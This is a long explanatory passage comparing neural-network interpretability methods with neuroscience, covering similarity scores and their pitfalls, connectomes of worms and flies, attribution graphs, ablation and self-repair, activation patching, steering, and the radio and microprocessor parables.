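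### Scores that miss what matters

A score that matches layers by depth may not track what those layers can do. In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt argued that a score should change when an alteration affects how a network functions and stay the same otherwise. To test this, they trained networks from different starting weights and deleted principal components from their layers. They compared each score with how well probes could read information from the altered layers and how well the networks handled unfamiliar data.

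Scores in the CCA family tended to exaggerate harmless differences between training runs, while CKA tended to stay high despite damage. The four-input example shows why. Deleting pattern q from layer X leaves a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.99995, even though the network would now fail if it needed q to answer correctly. Ding and colleagues found that an older method, orthogonal Procrustes analysis, did surprisingly well. It rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. In some of their settings, though, every score failed.

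CKA is also very sensitive to inputs with extreme activations. When each layer has a single unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. If their activations on four inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), CKA is 0. Adding a fifth input that gives an activation of 10 in both layers raises it to 0.91, although CKA on the first four inputs alone is still 0. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed mathematically in 2022 that moving the representations of a subset of inputs can change CKA considerably even when a linear classifier can still separate the classes. They also altered networks so that their CKA scores changed substantially while their behaviour stayed much the same.

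A second group of problems concerns the stimuli. The image classifiers that relied on anglers' fingers to identify fish would arrange photographs of anglers holding fish much as a fish expert would, so RSA would rate the two as similar. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built a case simple enough to work out exactly. They defined made-up objects with two features each and two systems that process them differently. The similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other.

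For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle happened to rise and fall together, and the two systems' matrices were highly correlated. For a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle did not vary together and the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect. They report the same problems with real recordings from monkey and human cortex, and argue that the nested categories in standard image sets make such coincidences likely. This undermines the inference that monkeys and people arrange pictures by the same process, but not the finding that they arrange them similarly.

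Conversely, a network's similarity matrix can change when its function does not. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when the inputs have a symmetry, many arrangements of activity work equally well for a network but give different similarity matrices. A network can drift from one of these arrangements to another as it continues to train.

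In fMRI studies, researchers usually estimate each activity pattern from noisy scans by linear regression. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows that this step can introduce false structure into the similarity matrix. Language-model researchers avoid this particular problem because they can read activations exactly.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a critique presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that a small, unrepresentative group of units can produce the similar behaviour that leads to high representational similarity scores. It concludes that standard scores cannot distinguish two networks that share circuits from two whose combined outputs merely match.

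### Similarity between random numbers

Even with well-chosen inputs, two unrelated layers can score well above zero. If two layers each have d units whose activations are independent random noise, their expected linear CKA over n inputs is roughly

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two layers of random units score about 0.43 if each has 768 units and about 0.89 if each has 8,192. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so chance affects them less, but the score still tends to rise with width. On a fixed set of inputs, large models can therefore look more alike than small ones even if they aren't.

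*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a second source of inflation. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while an 80-layer and a 40-layer model have 3,200, and the highest of 3,200 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144.

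Other researchers had already published corrected versions of CKA, but those corrections apply only to CKA. Gröger and colleagues' solution works with any score:

1. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other model's, and recalculate the score. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations).
2. Find the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
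3. Report max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)), where s is the original score.

If the original score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. When a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, it has to repeat the search for each shuffle, using the same shuffled order for every layer. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

### Whether models converge on one representation

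These corrections matter most for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on large and varied data are converging on a common representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same things, and a sufficiently capable model of either would have to reconstruct the things that cast them. If the hypothesis is right, a feature that interpretability researchers find in one model probably exists in others.

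Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models trained only on text. They ran photographs through the vision models and the matching captions through the language models. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in a vision model, did the same for its caption in a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with the vision models. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

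Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, using 204 pairs of models from three language families and five vision families. Linear CKA between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85, since the chance level of that measure is about k/(n − 1), or 10/1,023 here, whatever the models' width.

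They conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are near one another, but not about how far apart those neighbours are or how the inputs are arranged overall. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the original hypothesis and does not contradict it, since models that matched in their full arrangement would also match in their neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is also not zero, and failing to find global convergence on 1,024 photographs does not show that there is none.

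*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement by ranking the criteria for alignment from strict to loose. Huh and colleagues claimed agreement by the strictest criterion, but their evidence, neighbour overlap, meets one of the loosest. A study can therefore confirm the overlap and still give little support to their claim.

Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. If a state responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it is unclear whether it represents "horses" or "horses or cows in the dark". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle this, because two models may both track something that merely accompanies horses in their training data. On this view, apparent convergence could come partly from shared accidental correlations, so the convergence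 hypothesis needs a test of how models use their representations in tasks.

Other evidence is more favourable. According to Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, a 2025 study matched the representations of a vision model and a language model without using any paired images and captions. That would be impossible if the two sets of representations had no structure in common.

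Mineault is less convinced that the brain is part of this convergence. Neural networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in IT, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. Work from 2025 found that image classifiers above about 70% accuracy predict these neurons less well than less accurate ones do. In 2026, Muzellec and Kar predicted network units from brain recordings and found this harder than predicting the brain from the network, which suggests that networks represent things IT doesn't.

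That seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's 2025 finding that brains and networks share a small set of dimensions. Mineault's explanation is that their method, which combined PCA with RSA, mainly detects high-variance directions. Networks could share those with the brain and still differ in many weaker ones, just as CKA barely changed when pattern q was lost.

### Images that make models disagree

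Researchers who compare networks with the visual cortex often use regression instead of RSA or CKA. They fit a weighted sum of a network's units to each recorded neuron, then measure how well it predicts the neuron's response to new images. This fitting is so flexible that very different networks score almost the same. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), their scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. RSA also failed to separate networks clearly when Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine designs on 62 pictures of objects in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. After training and fitting, all nine could predict the pattern of similarities between responses to the pictures in human inferior temporal cortex (IT).

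Ordinary photographs don't separate competing models. Faces that differ in shape usually also differ in colour and texture, so a model that tracks shape and one that tracks texture will make similar predictions. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, designed images on which the models make different predictions and tested people on them. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte gives the example of an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. Nearly all people and every model read an ordinary 3 correctly, but people's answers to the ambiguous digit support one model over the other.

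Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, used this approach to compare six networks as models of how people see faces. The networks had the same design but different training. Two learned to identify faces and two to compress and reconstruct them, with one of each pair trained on photographs and the other on computer-generated faces. A fifth learned to infer the settings that generated an artificial face, such as its shape and lighting, and the sixth learned to classify everyday objects. The team had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different the two looked, then measured how well each network's distances predicted the order.

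On randomly generated faces seen from the front, no network did significantly better than the others. On pairs designed to make the networks disagree, the two trained on artificial faces to identify or reconstruct them did significantly worse than the other four. One of those four, which recovered a face's settings, had also trained on artificial faces, so the training images can't be the whole explanation. All six fell further short of the best achievable score on the designed pairs than on the random ones, which suggests that the networks share flaws the random faces didn't reveal.

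The ranking of the networks also depended on the kind of face. When the heads turned, the network that recovered a face's settings and the one that reconstructed photographs ranked highest. On random photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people in photographs beat the other five even without specially designed pairs. Designed stimuli make a comparison more sensitive, but its result still depends on which stimuli the researchers choose.

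A more demanding test uses a network to control a neuron. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier, one of them trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. Both were fitted to recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques, and at many recording sites they predicted responses to ordinary photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each version to alter ten photographs in 11 small steps that should have steadily raised a site's firing rate, and showed the altered images to the monkeys.

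In the first monkey, the firing rates followed the steps with an average correlation of 0.855 for images from the robust version and 0.470 for images from the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust version had mainly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one had changed textures such as hair and fur. These averages come from only five recording sites in each animal. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), by Prince and many of the same researchers, extends the test to more of the leading models. Models that predicted brain activity equally well again differed in how well they controlled it.

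Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but be poor at controlling them. Suppose a neuron's response equals x₁, an image property with a standard deviation of 10 across photographs. A second property, x₂, such as very fine texture, has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the fitted model is x₁ + 3x₂, its predictions on photographs correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.9996. But to raise the predicted response most efficiently, a researcher has to change the image in the direction of the model's weights, (1, 3), which mostly means adding fine texture. The model predicts that a step of length 10 in that direction will raise the response by 31.6, but the actual increase is 3.2.

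The theory also explains why, in the larger study, some models that cannot produce effective images can still predict which images from other models will work. The other models' images look more like natural photographs, so they change x₂ very little, and the mistaken weight on x₂ does not hurt the predictions.

Limiting how many of a model's units a regression can use is another way to separate models with equal scores, and it needs no new recordings. The regression can predict a recorded neuron from a single unit if the network contains one that behaves like it, but otherwise it may need a mixture of thousands to predict the neuron equally well. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that limiting the regression to a few units generally separated trained networks more clearly from untrained ones.

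## Wiring diagrams, lesions and stimulation

Similarity scores compare how two systems respond, but they do not show which parts of a system cause others to respond. To find that out, researchers either trace the connections between parts or interfere with a part and measure what changes. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have developed four pairs of matching methods for doing this.

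| In a brain | In an artificial network | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectomics | Circuit analysis, attribution graphs | Nothing | Which parts connect, and how strongly | One part can influence another |
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation | Removes a part's normal output | What the system does worse | The rest of the system does worse without that part |
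| Transplanting a state (rarely possible) | Activation patching | Replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input | Whether behaviour shifts to match the other input | The part carries a difference between the inputs that later parts use |
| Microstimulation | Steering | Adds activity | Whether behaviour shifts as expected | Activity there can cause the behaviour |

### A complete map of a worm

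The hermaphrodite form of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published its wiring diagram, or connectome, which they had traced through electron microscope images of thin slices. The diagram had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), which set out to complete the diagram, warned that wiring was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be enough.

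The wiring diagram of *C. elegans* has not been enough to explain the worm's behaviour. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind this behaviour are still incompletely described and that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are unknown. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, still call the relationship between its wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved.

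One reason is that the map shows where synapses are but not what they do. Sar and colleagues note that there is little direct evidence of which synapses excite and which inhibit, so modellers usually assume that 26 neurons inhibit and the rest excite. The same wiring can produce different activity depending on these signs. Suppose neuron A connects to B directly and also through C. If C excites B, the two routes reinforce each other and B keeps firing. If C inhibits B, B may fire briefly and then stop.

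The map also misses signals sent outside synapses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The responses differed from what models based on anatomy predicted, and experiments on mutant worms showed that signalling outside synapses caused part of the difference.

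A worm's wiring does not fix its activity. The same neurons coordinate differently when the worm roams for food than when it stays in one place. The connectome has been more useful for locomotion. In Sar and colleagues' simulation, the forward and backward crawling circuits mostly stayed within separate groups of neurons that responded alike, while sensory circuits were spread over several groups.

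### Running a fly's wiring

Recent work on the fruit fly suggests that wiring can explain more than the history of research on the worm implies. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a simulation with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord. They copied the cells' settings from an earlier model and did not train the network. They then put it in a simulated body, where one fixed rule converted odours and approaching objects into sensory firing, and another converted the firing of leg motor neurons into steps.

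The simulated flies reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When the team shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections and their signs, the flies reached only 18%. This behaviour therefore depends on which neurons connect to which.

The failures showed what the map lacks. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers the escape jump connects to a leg motor neuron through both chemical synapses and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The simulation had only the 13 chemical synapses, and the signal did not get through until the team added a connection to stand in for the gap junctions. Each of two test odours also activated 68% of the cells in an area that stores smell memories, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. To reduce this, the team had to weaken one class of synapses to 15% of its mapped strength.

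### Tracing one prompt through a language model

Interpretability researchers start with a better wiring diagram than neuroscientists do, because it gives the sign and strength of every connection and omits no signals. In circuit analysis, they try to find the connected parts that carry out a particular computation. Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement consists of 200 neurons, while other researchers use features from sparse dictionaries as the parts.

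In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its output for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations.
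2. Run the prompt and fix the attention patterns at the values they take in the original model. Add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

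For example, if a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, that connection has a value of 2 in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of some capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

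The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph by intervening in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

| Features inhibited | Texas features | "Say a capital" features | "Say Austin" features | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | weaker | largely unaffected | weaker | other state capitals |
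| Capital | largely unaffected | weaker | weaker | words that are not capitals |

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

These tests are not fully independent of the graph. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas".

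They estimate that the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They call their published cases a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, but the tests take more time.

### Interference weights

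An attribution graph explains a model's behavior on only one prompt. A single wiring diagram for all prompts would be far more useful, and researchers can in principle calculate one. Features affect one another through the residual stream, so the strength of a connection depends on how closely the direction one feature writes aligns with the direction the next one reads. The dot product of the two directions is called a virtual weight.

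Superposition makes these directions overlap, which creates connections that serve no purpose. Take a stream with two dimensions and three possible next words, read along the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose training has given the current word the output (3, 4) in order to promote A by 3 and B by 4. The same output promotes C by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the largest of the three connections is accidental. Anthropic uses the term "interference weight" for a connection like this, which is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

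In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a trained one-layer transformer. Its largest virtual weight from the fragment "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still completes ACETYLCHOLINE correctly because contributions from its other parts outweigh this one.

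Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight to separate useful connections from interference. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. A weight's size was often a poor guide to either. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same fragment. For a feature that detects Chinese text, however, the largest weights were the useful ones.

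Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, but the remaining weights were still far too many to read. The original model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of a random sample of these helped the model at least slightly. Keeping only 2% would still leave about twice as many numbers as in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparser description would need different features. If so, good labels for the current ones would not be enough.

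Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding this problem was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for a single prompt leaves out a large weight between two features that are never active together. Unlike the worm's map, which lacked important signals, a language model's complete map includes a great many connections that don't matter.

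### Songs that come back

If the connections are hard to read, a researcher can remove a part and see what breaks. Neuroscientists have done this for well over a century and have learned that the result depends on how and when they remove the part.

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song. A brain area called HVC appears to generate its timing, and another area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory input. For *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues destroyed Nif in five birds with a toxin. When the birds next sang, two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five birds, the team silenced Nif temporarily with the drug muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches and of adults without HVC. The same dose just above Nif did not have this effect, so the drug probably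 did not change the songs by spreading into HVC.

The silencing experiment suggests that Nif is essential to the song, but the lesion experiment suggests that it isn't. To resolve this, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and recovered over the following hours. Some early songs were badly degraded, but by the second day both the song and the accompanying HVC activity had largely returned. In a simulation, HVC recovered in the same way if its neurons adjusted their excitability to make up for the lost input. Silencing Nif had disrupted the song by suddenly removing input to HVC, which can adapt to that loss over time.

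Otchy and colleagues found the same conflict in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the skill, but destroying it did not, even though the rats did not practice between the lesion and the test. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team discovered this by chance, after an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex.

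Permanent lesions can mislead in the other direction. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, explains that destroying either brain area causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. A researcher who destroyed one area and tested the animal a month later might wrongly conclude that it had no part in eye movements. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result in mice planning a movement. After experimenters silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the planning period ended.

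### Language models that repair themselves

Ablation is much cleaner than surgery because a researcher can remove exactly one attention head, test the model on a million tokens and put the head back. The researcher still has to decide what to put in its place. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation uses its average output, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a milder version, which makes a head attend equally to all earlier positions, so it still passes information on, but not selectively.

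Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how well models compensate for the loss of an attention head. They compared the head's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, with how far that score fell when they resample-ablated the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found this self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

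Part of the explanation is that a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before it scores the next token. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so everything else is divided by a smaller number. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head directly contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head amplifies everything else by 2%. The score becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a fall of 0.31, so the rescaling alone hides 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

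Other repairs involve later parts of the network. Some neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, and they cancel less when the head is gone. Other heads take over the removed head's job. The first known case came from GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and when researchers remove them, later "backup" heads copy it instead. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally hold back copied names explain 39% of the self-repair in this task.

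Hu and colleagues present the finches and the language models as examples of the same problem, but the two recover differently. HVC took hours to days to adjust, and a researcher could watch it change. A language model's weights do not change during an ablation, and the repair happens within a single pass through the network, so waiting would not help. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put a network in a state it has never been in. Some self-repair may be a side effect of this rather than something the model learned to do.

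They think circuit analysis can still work in most cases despite the problem. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they would stay at the top of the list even if their importance were substantially underestimated. Parts near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Double dissociation

Even a lasting, well-measured deficit does not show what the missing part did. If damage to one brain area impairs reading but not picture naming, reading may depend specifically on that area, or it may be the harder task. If both tasks draw on one pool of capacity, and reading needs 80% of it while naming needs 40%, damage that leaves 60% would impair only reading.

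Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation to rule out the single-pool account. For example, damage to one area impairs reading but not naming, and damage to another does the reverse. If both tasks drew on a single pool, no amount of damage could impair naming alone.

The Dallas experiment has the same structure, applied to intermediate steps. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the "say a capital" features, while inhibiting the capital features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas features. The second test ruled out the possibility that the "say a capital" features were just hard to disturb.

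A double dissociation still does not prove that a system has separate modules. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that damage to an artificial network trained to read could impair its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind. Evidence from a double dissociation is strongest when the researchers have said in advance which quantities should change and which should not, as in the Dallas case.

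### Patching and steering

Ablation removes information, while activation patching replaces it. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one part's activation from the first run into the second, and lets the model continue. The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

share restored = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

Suppose the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento" is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. If copying one layer's activation from the Dallas run into the Oakland run raises the difference from −4 to 2, the patch restores 6 of the 8 points separating the two runs, or 75%. The copied activation must carry information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later layers must use it. Feucht and colleagues used the same logic when they copied part of a sum into a question about months.

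The direction of copying matters. If two heads can each supply the answer, replacing the activity of one in a working run changes little, just as destroying one eye-movement area had little effect, but copying the activity of either into a failing run may restore the answer. Hu and colleagues also note that results vary with how researchers construct the second input and which measure they use.

Neuroscientists can't copy the state of a whole neural population from one moment to another. Among these experiments, the one that came closest to this used a simulated fly. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful walks and replayed them with the senses switched off. The flies reached about 2% of the odour sources, so the commands were useful only with sensory feedback.

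Neuroscientists can, however, add activity. Researchers have used stimulation to find the functions of brain areas since the nineteenth century (Krug, Salzman and Waddell, 2015, *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*). In microstimulation, they pass a weak current through an electrode. For example, stimulating cells in a monkey's visual area MT that prefer one direction of motion makes the monkey more likely to report that direction. According to *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, the cells at a good stimulation site must respond to the relevant property, and stimulating them must significantly affect the rest of the circuit.

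Steering is the language-model equivalent of stimulation, and researchers can steer along a direction, such as honesty, or by turning up a single feature. The second requirement appears to apply here too, since researchers at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

Successful stimulation shows that activity at a site can produce a behaviour, but the system may normally produce it another way. Stimulation can also disrupt a behaviour that does not depend on the site. Rats trained by Otchy and colleagues lost their lever-pressing skill when light activated their motor cortex, although they could perform it after that area was destroyed.

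Steering is more convincing when the steered features are also active without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are often active at the line break, before the second line begins. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed the final word's probability, but only when the team intervened at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes this way.

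### Borrowing from network neuroscience

These methods mostly examine one part or path at a time. Network neuroscientists instead describe a brain as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and measure properties of the whole graph. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that interpretability researchers adopt these measures under strict conditions.

The paper's main condition is a "graph contract", in which researchers state, before measuring anything, which components are the nodes, how they will turn positive and negative effects into edges, which prompts they will use, which random graphs they will compare against, and what behaviour the graph should predict. Otherwise, according to the paper, the results will mostly reflect choices made while preparing the data.

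Small-world structure shows why the comparison matters. A small-world network is highly clustered, like a group of friends who all know each other, but has short paths between distant nodes. Researchers measure this as

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

where C is the network's clustering, L is its average path length, and C_rand and L_rand are the same quantities in comparable random graphs. Suppose a transformer's graph has a clustering of 0.40 and an average path length of 2.5. If fully random graphs have values of 0.10 and 2.0, σ is 3.2, which looks impressive. But a transformer's layers already restrict which parts can connect. If random graphs with the same layers and density have values of 0.38 and 2.4, σ is about 1.01, and the trained weights have added almost nothing.

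The paper lists eight predictions and says what would count against each. Four of them are:

| Property | Prediction | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world structure | Transformers have more of it than matched random graphs, and highly connected hubs help predict behaviour | σ is no higher than in the random graphs, and hubs predict no better than single units |
| Rich club | The best-connected heads, neurons or features connect to one another more than chance would produce, and tend to be the important ones | They connect no more than chance, or overlap with the important parts only at random |
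| Modularity | Densely connected groups match functions such as copying or refusing | The match is no better than random |
| Control | The parts that graph theory identifies as best for control overlap with the steering targets that patching finds | The two sets do not overlap |

*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments on transformers, so nobody yet knows whether these predictions hold. Research on the worm gives reason for caution. Researchers have known for years that its connectome has small-world structure and hubs, as *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes, but Sar and colleagues say there is still no consensus on whether its structural modules correspond to functional units. The most persuasive test of this kind may be Minnick and colleagues' test on the fly. They ran the shuffled network in the same body and counted how many odour sources it reached,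 rather than comparing a summary statistic with its value in random graphs.

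## The radio and the microprocessor

Researchers who trace a worm's wiring or remove a language model's attention heads usually don't know the right answer, so they can't tell whether their methods find it. They can test the methods on a machine that engineers already understand. In 2002 a biologist jokingly imagined doing this with a radio, and two neuroscientists later did it with a computer chip.

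### Biologists and a broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he complained that the more facts researchers in his field collected, the less they understood. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis. More than 23,000 papers had appeared on a single protein, p53, yet its function seemed only to get more mysterious.

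A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair his old transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, and the biologists would know only that it was a box that should play music.

In "Can a biologist fix a radio?", biologists trying to understand a radio would start by getting a grant to buy many identical working ones. They would open the radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles at close range and study the ones that malfunctioned. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire matters because it leads to a long, extendable metal object, which is named the Most Important Component.

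Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until someone finds a switch, named the Undoubtedly Most Important Component, that determines which of the two a radio needs.

The two objects are presumably antennas for different wavebands, and the switch selects the band. The biologists' observations are all correct, but they name each part after what happened when it broke, which doesn't explain what the part does.

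Lazebnik expected a complete catalogue of parts and connections to help with some repairs, such as replacing a component that is black and smells burnt. The catalogue would not help if several adjustable components were out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show it.

Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a better language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with arrows. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the key values of each component, so any engineer can read it, recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device, and calculate what the circuit will do. When colleagues said that cells were too complex for this, he replied that an approach that is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one.

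In 2014 the psychologist Joshua Brown brought the parable to neuroscience in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. He wrote that an engineer who has traced the radio's parts and drawn the circuit diagram has understood the radio and can reproduce its function. With a more complicated machine, reproducing the function turned out to be much easier than understanding it.

### A chip as a laboratory animal

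Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. The group used the wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run video games.

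Jonas and Kording treated a microprocessor as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They recorded every transistor while each game started up, with nobody playing, and then analysed the recordings using methods from neuroscience.

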